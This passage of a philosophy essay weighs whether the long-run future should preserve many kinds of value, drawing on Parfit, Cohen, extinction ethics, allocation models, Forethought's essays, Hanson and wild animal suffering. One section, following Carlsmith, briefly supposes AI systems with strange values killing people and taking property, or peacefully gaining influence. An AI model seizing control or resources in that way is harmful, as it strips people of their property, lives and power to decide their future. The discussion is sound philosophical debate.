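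Parfit reached Z in small steps from a much better world, A, with more people and slightly worse lives at each step. *Reflections on Repugnant Conclusion* (2023), a blog post, recounts that he also imagined the world losing Mozart's music between A and B, Haydn's in the next step, and Venice in the one after that. He tentatively concluded that such a step makes the world worse, even if it greatly benefits people overall, because they lose one of the best things in life. He called this view perfectionism.

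Perfectionism protects excellence, but not necessarily variety. It gives no reason to keep muzak, and someone who thought all the best things in life were musical could accept the loss of painting. It also needs a ranking of good things, which different species may rank differently, as people and zebra finches do with birdsong. If it allows no exceptions, it forbids giving up Venice to cure any number of painful diseases.

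The blogger objects that nobody can picture the decision that would create a universe of mediocre lives. People don't face that decision now, but a civilisation settling other planets might have to choose between a few rich lives and a great many modest ones.

### Cohen on keeping what exists

In "Rescuing Conservatism", published posthumously in 2011, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have a reason to keep a valuable thing even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. He thought that someone who would always make the exchange cares about the amount of value in the world but does not value the thing itself. Cohen accepted that a much better replacement could justify a loss. He was also a lifelong socialist and did not want to conserve injustice.

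Suppose this reason adds a fifth to the worth of whatever already exists. A meadow worth 100 should then be replaced only by something worth more than 120. This extra worth explains why people can mourn the dodo without mourning all the birds that never evolved.

But the bonus depends on what happened to come first. If intelligent bees had settled the Earth before people, their way of life would have the bonus instead of the human one. The bonus can also block progress. If each of ten possible replacements is 10% better than the one before, someone who follows this rule would refuse every step but accept a jump straight to the last, which is worth about 2.6 times as much as the original.

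Cohen was also thinking mainly of particular things. A person can love one old oak without caring whether oaks exist on other planets, so his argument needs an extra step to justify preserving whole kinds of things.

### What extinction would cost besides welfare

Philosophers have examined that extra step most closely for humanity. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) describes three proposals. Johann Frick thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, like a great work of art, and that people who appreciate this value will want humanity to survive. Samuel Scheffler also thinks humanity's own value gives people reason to extend the chain of generations. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that earlier people made grave sacrifices for later generations, and that those sacrifices will be worthwhile only if later generations exist and live well.

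A fourth proposal comes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if the human story stopped while some of its long projects were incomplete. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen, 2023) develops this idea with science as the main example. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, but science took off only in the last few centuries, and nobody thinks it is nearly finished. Knutzen argues that the reason to continue the human story comes from knowledge, friendship and beauty, and not from goals such as justice, which concern how people should live together if the story goes on.

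This differs from Scheffler's view that valuing something involves wanting it to last. A culture that never changed again could satisfy that wish, but it would leave the business unfinished. Neither view applies strongly to octopuses, because they have no projects that run for generations and people are less attached to them than to humanity.

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns asks what people want to save. She imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives, but without complex language, art or science. If this seems about as bad as extinction, people must care more about human abilities than about the species. Other beings with the same abilities could then carry humanity on after the last human died, which would make them a good substitute.

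She also compares humanity to a forest. People can respect the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes, but a forest lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. Someone who values a forest therefore needs a certain number of trees, but not as many as possible. The same is true of kinds of life. A few thousand octopuses could keep the kind going, and a few trillion would add nothing to its survival.

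Fanciullo argues that any value of this sort will conflict with welfare. Suppose the future contains 1,000 lives, each worth either +1 or −1, and humanity's existence adds 10. If 496 lives are good and 504 are bad, welfare sums to −8, but the extra 10 makes the future better than extinction. It seems wrong to bring 504 people into lives not worth living, and only 496 into good ones, so that humanity can go on. A defender could say that the extra value counts only when welfare is positive, but Fanciullo thinks any such limit is arbitrary. He concludes that only the welfare of future lives gives people reason to prevent extinction.

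The objection is strong against a large extra value but weaker against a small one, because people do accept some unhappiness for other goods. A novelist may reasonably finish a great book even though the work makes her last years slightly unhappy on balance. But she chooses this for herself, which the 504 people would not do.

In *A good exit*, Handfield starts from the fact that humans cannot last forever, because the stars will eventually burn out. Some generation has to be the last, and its members will see their projects cut short. Delaying extinction spares whoever would otherwise have been last, but passes the same misfortune to a later generation. He concludes that the main reasons to prolong the species belong to the people near its end, and that impartial reasons may eventually favour stopping sooner. His argument also applies to other species. Conservation can help the octopus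 survive longer, but not forever, so a defender of variety has to explain why surviving longer is better.

### Dividing the resources

In a simple model, whether the best future has one kind of life or many depends on whether more of the same kind keeps adding the same value. Suppose there are several kinds of life, that v is the value a kind produces per unit of resources, and that r is the share of all resources it receives. On the total view, the value of the future is the sum of v × r across all kinds. Each unit of resources then adds the most value when it goes to the kind with the highest v, so that kind should get everything.

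Now suppose that each addition to a kind is worth less than the one before, and that the value of the future is the sum of v × √r over all kinds, where v is a kind's value and r is its share. At the best division, moving a little from one kind to another makes no difference, so the gain from adding a little more, v/(2√r), must be the same for every kind. Each share is therefore proportional to v². If three kinds have values of 3, 2 and 1, their shares are 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14.

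The total value is then √14, or about 3.74. If the third kind disappears and the other two divide its share, the total falls to √13, or about 3.61, a loss of 3.6%. Losing the best kind would reduce the total by about 40%, and keeping only the best kind would reduce it by about 20%.

The square root is only one possible curve. If value rises as r to the power a, the best shares are as follows:

| Power a | Kind worth 3 | Kind worth 2 | Kind worth 1 | Loss if the last kind disappears |
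|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | none |
| 0.9 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.002% | 0.0002% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 29% | 7% | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 33% | 15% | 14% |

Small departures from the total view therefore make little practical difference, since someone who thinks variety matters slightly would still devote nearly all resources to one kind of value. But giving another kind even a tiny share can be well worth it. With the square root, if the third kind gets 1% of resources instead of its ideal 7%, it still adds 60% of the value it could have added.

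A total utilitarian will reject the curve, because the billionth happy octopus enjoys its life as much as the first. The curve also implies that human lives would be worth less if beings just like humans lived in a galaxy that nobody can ever reach. But it is hard to believe that a doctor should care less about saving a patient after learning about these distant people.

The result also depends on how one counts kinds. Suppose biologists divide octopuses into two kinds, each as valuable as the original and with half the resources. The formula then gives them 41% more value, although the animals have not changed. One remedy is to give less credit to very similar kinds, much as phylogenetic diversity gives little credit for a second species on a short branch. But animals with very different ancestors can have similar lives, so ancestry may be the wrong measure for values.

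### Insurance against a mistake

Even someone who accepts the total view might keep several kinds because they could be wrong about which is best. Suppose there is a chance p that a neglected kind will turn out to be worth v, and that people could rebuild it at a cost of k. (Here p is not the chance that a lost kind returns, as it was in the formula for expected loss.) If the kind has gone and turns out to be valuable, people can either pay k to rebuild it or do without v, and they will choose whichever costs less. Keeping it is therefore worth

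p × min(v, k)

If v is 100 and p is one in ten, keeping a kind that nobody could rebuild is worth 10. If people could rebuild it for 20, keeping it is worth only 2. So even a kind that might be very valuable needs little protection if it is easy to recover. When nobody can recover a kind, it may deserve protection even if most people doubt its worth.

An archive can lower k. In this example, an archive that made the kind recoverable for 20 would be worth 8, and keeping the kind alive as well would add only 2 more. But archives can fail. If rebuilding has only an even chance of working, and people learn whether it will work before committing the 20, keeping the kind alive would add 0.1 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100) = 6.

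The calculation leaves out the good that the kind would have done in the meantime, since frozen cells don't enjoy anything. It also assumes that people can discover the worth of something they no longer have. They might never learn that an octopus's way of experiencing the world was valuable if there were no octopuses left to study.

### Archives for later revival

Some archives already work. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway opened in 2008 and holds duplicates of seeds from collections around the world. When the Syrian war cut scientists off from their seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew their duplicates from Svalbard in 2015, grew them in Morocco and Lebanon, and later sent fresh seeds back. In 2020 scientists cloned a black-footed ferret from cells that a zoo had kept frozen since 1988. Another clone from the same cells gave birth in 2024.

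Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made a similar proposal for AI systems in 2022. They suggested storing enough information about the most advanced ones to reconstruct them later if their interests turn out to matter. Storage takes few resources compared with running the systems, and it leaves the decision to people in the future, who may know more.

In *Eigenism*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) explains why the last copy matters most. If only a thousand copies of *Hamlet* remained, shredding 999 would not destroy the play, but shredding the last one would. He measures how much of an identity each carrier holds by dividing the credit for a piece of information by the number of carriers that share it.

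This is more useful for judging what a loss destroys than for deciding how many copies to keep. If an archive has a 1% chance of burning down each year, it has about a 63% chance of being lost within a century. If there are three independent archives and their keepers replace any that burn, the chance of losing all three in any given year is one in a million. War or neglect could threaten all of them together, so the true risk is higher.

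A civilisation that kept only archives would save a lot of space, but recovery would become harder as the living relatives, teachers and habitats it depends on disappeared.

### How small is the target?

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the Better Futures essays for the research organisation Forethought, are less confident that people will find the best use of resources at all. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best one humanity could realistically reach. They argue that even a solar system of a hundred billion happy, free people, without war or needless suffering, could fall far short of the best future, and that on most plausible moral views only a narrow range of futures is mostly great.

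People could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies. If value is proportional to resources, a perfect civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. On such views, one use of matter and energy is also likely to be the most efficient at producing value, perhaps a planet with a long history or a brief moment of bliss in a small computer. Almost everything should then go to that use, and a future that chose a slightly different one could lose most of the available value.

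Moorhouse and MacAskill, like Yudkowsky, think a single flaw could ruin an otherwise good future. One of their examples is the balance between similarity and diversity. A universe of identical blissful lives could lose almost all its potential value if variety matters, while a varied universe could waste most of its resources on inferior lives if variety doesn't matter.

To illustrate this, they treat the value of the future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In one version there are five factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03, and one future in a thousand scores above roughly 0.48.

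This model suggests that variety is also useful as a way of searching. If 1,000 separate societies each drew their own five numbers, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one scored above 0.48, and the others could then copy it. The search works only if the societies differ and people can recognise the best one, but members of each society might simply prefer their own.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that many views that put a ceiling on value are very sensitive to bad things, although these views seem more forgiving because a civilisation could come close to the ceiling without using all the available resources. Suppose one excellent solar system is enough to get more than halfway to the ceiling, and that bad things count in the same way towards a floor. One solar system's worth of misery, scattered among all the reachable stars, would then cancel more than half the value of a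 perfect future. Keeping misery below that level would be hard in a universe with many independent societies.

One comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a forum discussion of the essays, warns against assuming that a future that achieves only "a tiny fraction of the best" would be "barren". The present world without its harm and pain might be such a future, and most people would be delighted to live in it.

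### Would people agree, or could they trade?

A small target would matter less if people eventually agreed where it was. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that they probably will not. People agree today about health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. With far more powerful technology, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values knowledge would want to create very different minds. People's moral views may also move further apart as they reflect more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. So far, people have done only a little of this reflection.

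The essay considers both sides of the dispute between Street and the realists. If independent moral truths exist, as realists hold, they may seem so alien that people who learn them will not act on them. If none exist, nothing ensures that people with different starting points will reach the same moral views. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments led him to raise his estimate to nearly 10%, then to settle on 5% to 10%.

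He is more optimistic now mainly because people who disagree can trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, and a small group of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep this galaxy and let the minority have the others, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. People can also create goods that satisfy two views at once. Someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who have both.

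Trade can therefore produce a varied future even if nobody values variety. It works best between people who want different things. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Forethought expects the same difficulty when two groups both value resources without limit but disagree about their best use.

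In such a bargain, a kind of value that is easy to satisfy could survive on a tiny share of the resources. If one galaxy in a billion went to people who wanted to preserve forests and octopuses, nobody else would notice the loss. But octopuses cannot bargain for themselves, and a kind of value that nobody powerful wanted to preserve would get nothing, however worthwhile it was.

The same freedom to bargain also allows threats. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless animal lovers handed over resources. On views that treat suffering as especially bad, the harm could outweigh much of the good even if people carried out only a few such threats. Forethought also warns that a few people could hold all the power and that a majority could ban things only a minority values.

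### Carlsmith on living with other people's values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a different reason to leave room for many ways of life. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who are unusual only in that they love making paperclips and fill their garages and warehouses with them. In a liberal society, what they do with their own property is their own business, as it is for stamp collectors and Mormons, even though a utilitarian may think the paperclips are a waste.

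Carlsmith uses the example to separate two fears about AI systems with strange values. One is that they will kill people and take their property, which ordinary morality clearly forbids. The other is that they will gain influence peacefully and use it for things that people find worthless. Liberal principles give much weaker grounds for objecting to this. He thinks people should be the sort of agents that aliens would not need to fear, which means giving some weight to what others want, respecting their boundaries and helping them when this takes little sacrifice.

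Carlsmith also argues that if a small error in values ruins the future, as "Value is Fragile" claims, then other people's values should be almost as dangerous as an AI system's. Yudkowsky thinks that endlessly repeating one perfect experience would destroy nearly all value, yet some of Carlsmith's friends would accept such a future. By that standard, those friends are as bad as an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The same is true of anyone whose values change slightly after reading a book, so one could safely trust only one's present self to control the future. Carlsmith does not think Yudkowsky believes this, but he takes the argument as a reason to think less about whose values should control everything and more about how to balance power between people who disagree.

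This is a good argument against seizing control, but it protects kinds of value only indirectly. It gives reasons to respect the paperclip lovers, but no reason to keep making paperclips if they all lose interest. The argument is also clearest where people already own things. Nobody owns the distant galaxies, so respect for property doesn't settle how to divide them, and giving them to whoever arrives first could leave most of the universe to one impatient group.

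### Competition may decide anyway

All these proposals assume that somebody will choose the values that shape the long-run future. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that natural selection may determine them instead. Evolution favours creatures that behave as if they wanted many descendants, and humans do so through a muddle of separate desires such as hunger, lust and pride. He predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply and consciously value having more descendants, because a mind that understands this goal can pursue it in new environments.

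Hanson thinks this holds for biological and artificial descendants, and for whole communities that reproduce together. A strong government would only change the means, since selection would then favour those good at winning its support. He accepts that people can spend their resources on other things they value, such as building a useful bridge for everyone. But if this leaves them with fewer successors, such people will become rarer.

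A slight reproductive advantage is enough for one kind to dominate. If two kinds start out equally numerous and one leaves 0.1% more descendants per generation, it will outnumber the other by about 22,000 to one after 10,000 generations. Each kind's share of the future would then depend on its growth rate and not on its value.

Bostrom suggested in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) that if humour, music and play evolved partly as displays of skill, selection might stop favouring them once minds could test each other's abilities directly. He also imagined emulated workers who handed over one mental task after another to specialised programs until nobody conscious was left to enjoy an economy that could still be growing.

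Competition would not necessarily leave only one kind of value. A patient group that loved music could behave exactly like its most competitive rivals for as long as necessary and spend its wealth on music later, if it could ensure that its successors still loved music. Natural selection has also produced a great variety of creatures on Earth, because different places reward different ways of life. Hanson himself notes that there may be many stable outcomes, some of which could also serve other values, though he doubts they would last.

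Hanson and Bostrom both think that reliably controlling evolution would require a power that could coordinate the whole civilisation. Bostrom saw this as a possible solution, because it could tax purely competitive ways of life and subsidise worthwhile ones. Hanson fears that a civilisation that stopped evolving would slowly rot. The solution also conflicts with the case for balancing power, since an authority strong enough to protect every kind of value could just as easily abolish all but one.

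### The Babyeaters

Anyone who argues for a variety of values has to explain which kinds should not survive. In Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide" (2009), a human crew meets the Babyeaters, an alien species that eats most of its own children, who are conscious and die in great pain. The Babyeaters evolved to regard eating children as central to morality, and they are otherwise honest, cooperative and capable of art.

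None of the better arguments for keeping many kinds of value treats difference alone as valuable, so none implies that the Babyeaters deserve protection just because no other species is like them. Cohen wanted to keep things that are valuable, and Parfit was concerned with the best things in life. In the allocation model, a kind with a negative v should get no resources, however rare it is. Carlsmith would tolerate aliens who wasted their planets on paperclips, but he thinks preventing torture can justify crossing a boundary, even when the victims are the torturers' own children.

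The rest of Babyeater life is harder to judge, because their friendships and art might be as unusual and valuable as anything human, and destroying the species would destroy these too. In the story, a third species proposes to change the Babyeaters so that their children are not yet conscious when the adults eat them. In return, the third species and the humans would start eating unconscious infants of their own. This resembles the trades Forethought describes, since each side gets part of what it values. It would end the children's suffering, but the humans are horrified by their part of it, and the Babyeaters would lose the sacrifice that gave the act its meaning.

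People could also go wrong by calling too many things cruel. Every society finds some of its neighbours' customs repellent, and the Babyeaters find human parents immoral. A limit based on the conscious suffering of victims who have not consented is harder to abuse than one based on disgust. It would still condemn much that humans do, including most factory farming.

### Wild animals

It might also condemn much of nature. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a year, and in a stable population only about two of each pair's young survive to breed. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued from such facts that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment among wild animals. In 2019 he and Zach Groff found an error in his model and withdrew the general conclusion. Nobody knows whether a newly hatched cod feels anything, or how to weigh an ordinary day in a longer-lived animal's life against a painful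 death.

The uncertainty matters more if people spread life to other planets. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalist and suffering-focused views on which settling other stars would be a catastrophe and the only good outcome would be to leave most of the universe empty. Environmentalists and people focused on suffering would disagree about planets full of wild animals, which could be seen as valuable for their variety or as places of constant pain.

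But as an ecosystem gets more resources, its suffering grows faster than the value it adds through variety. Suppose a wild ecosystem with a share r of all resources adds √r in value by being distinctive, while its animals' net suffering subtracts 2r. Its net value peaks at a sixteenth of all resources, where it is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. At a quarter, the gain and the harm cancel out, and beyond that the ecosystem makes the future worse. The numbers are invented, but on any similar assumptions the case for variety supports keeping some wild nature, though not a galaxy full of it. Someone who thinks no amount of variety can justify suffering would keep no wild nature.

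People could also try to reduce the suffering while preserving the kind of value. European governments have vaccinated wild foxes against rabies for decades, mainly to protect people and livestock. This spares the foxes a terrible death and leaves their way of life much as it was. Ending predation would spare many more animals, but a fox that never hunted would lack much of what makes a fox's life different from a dog's.
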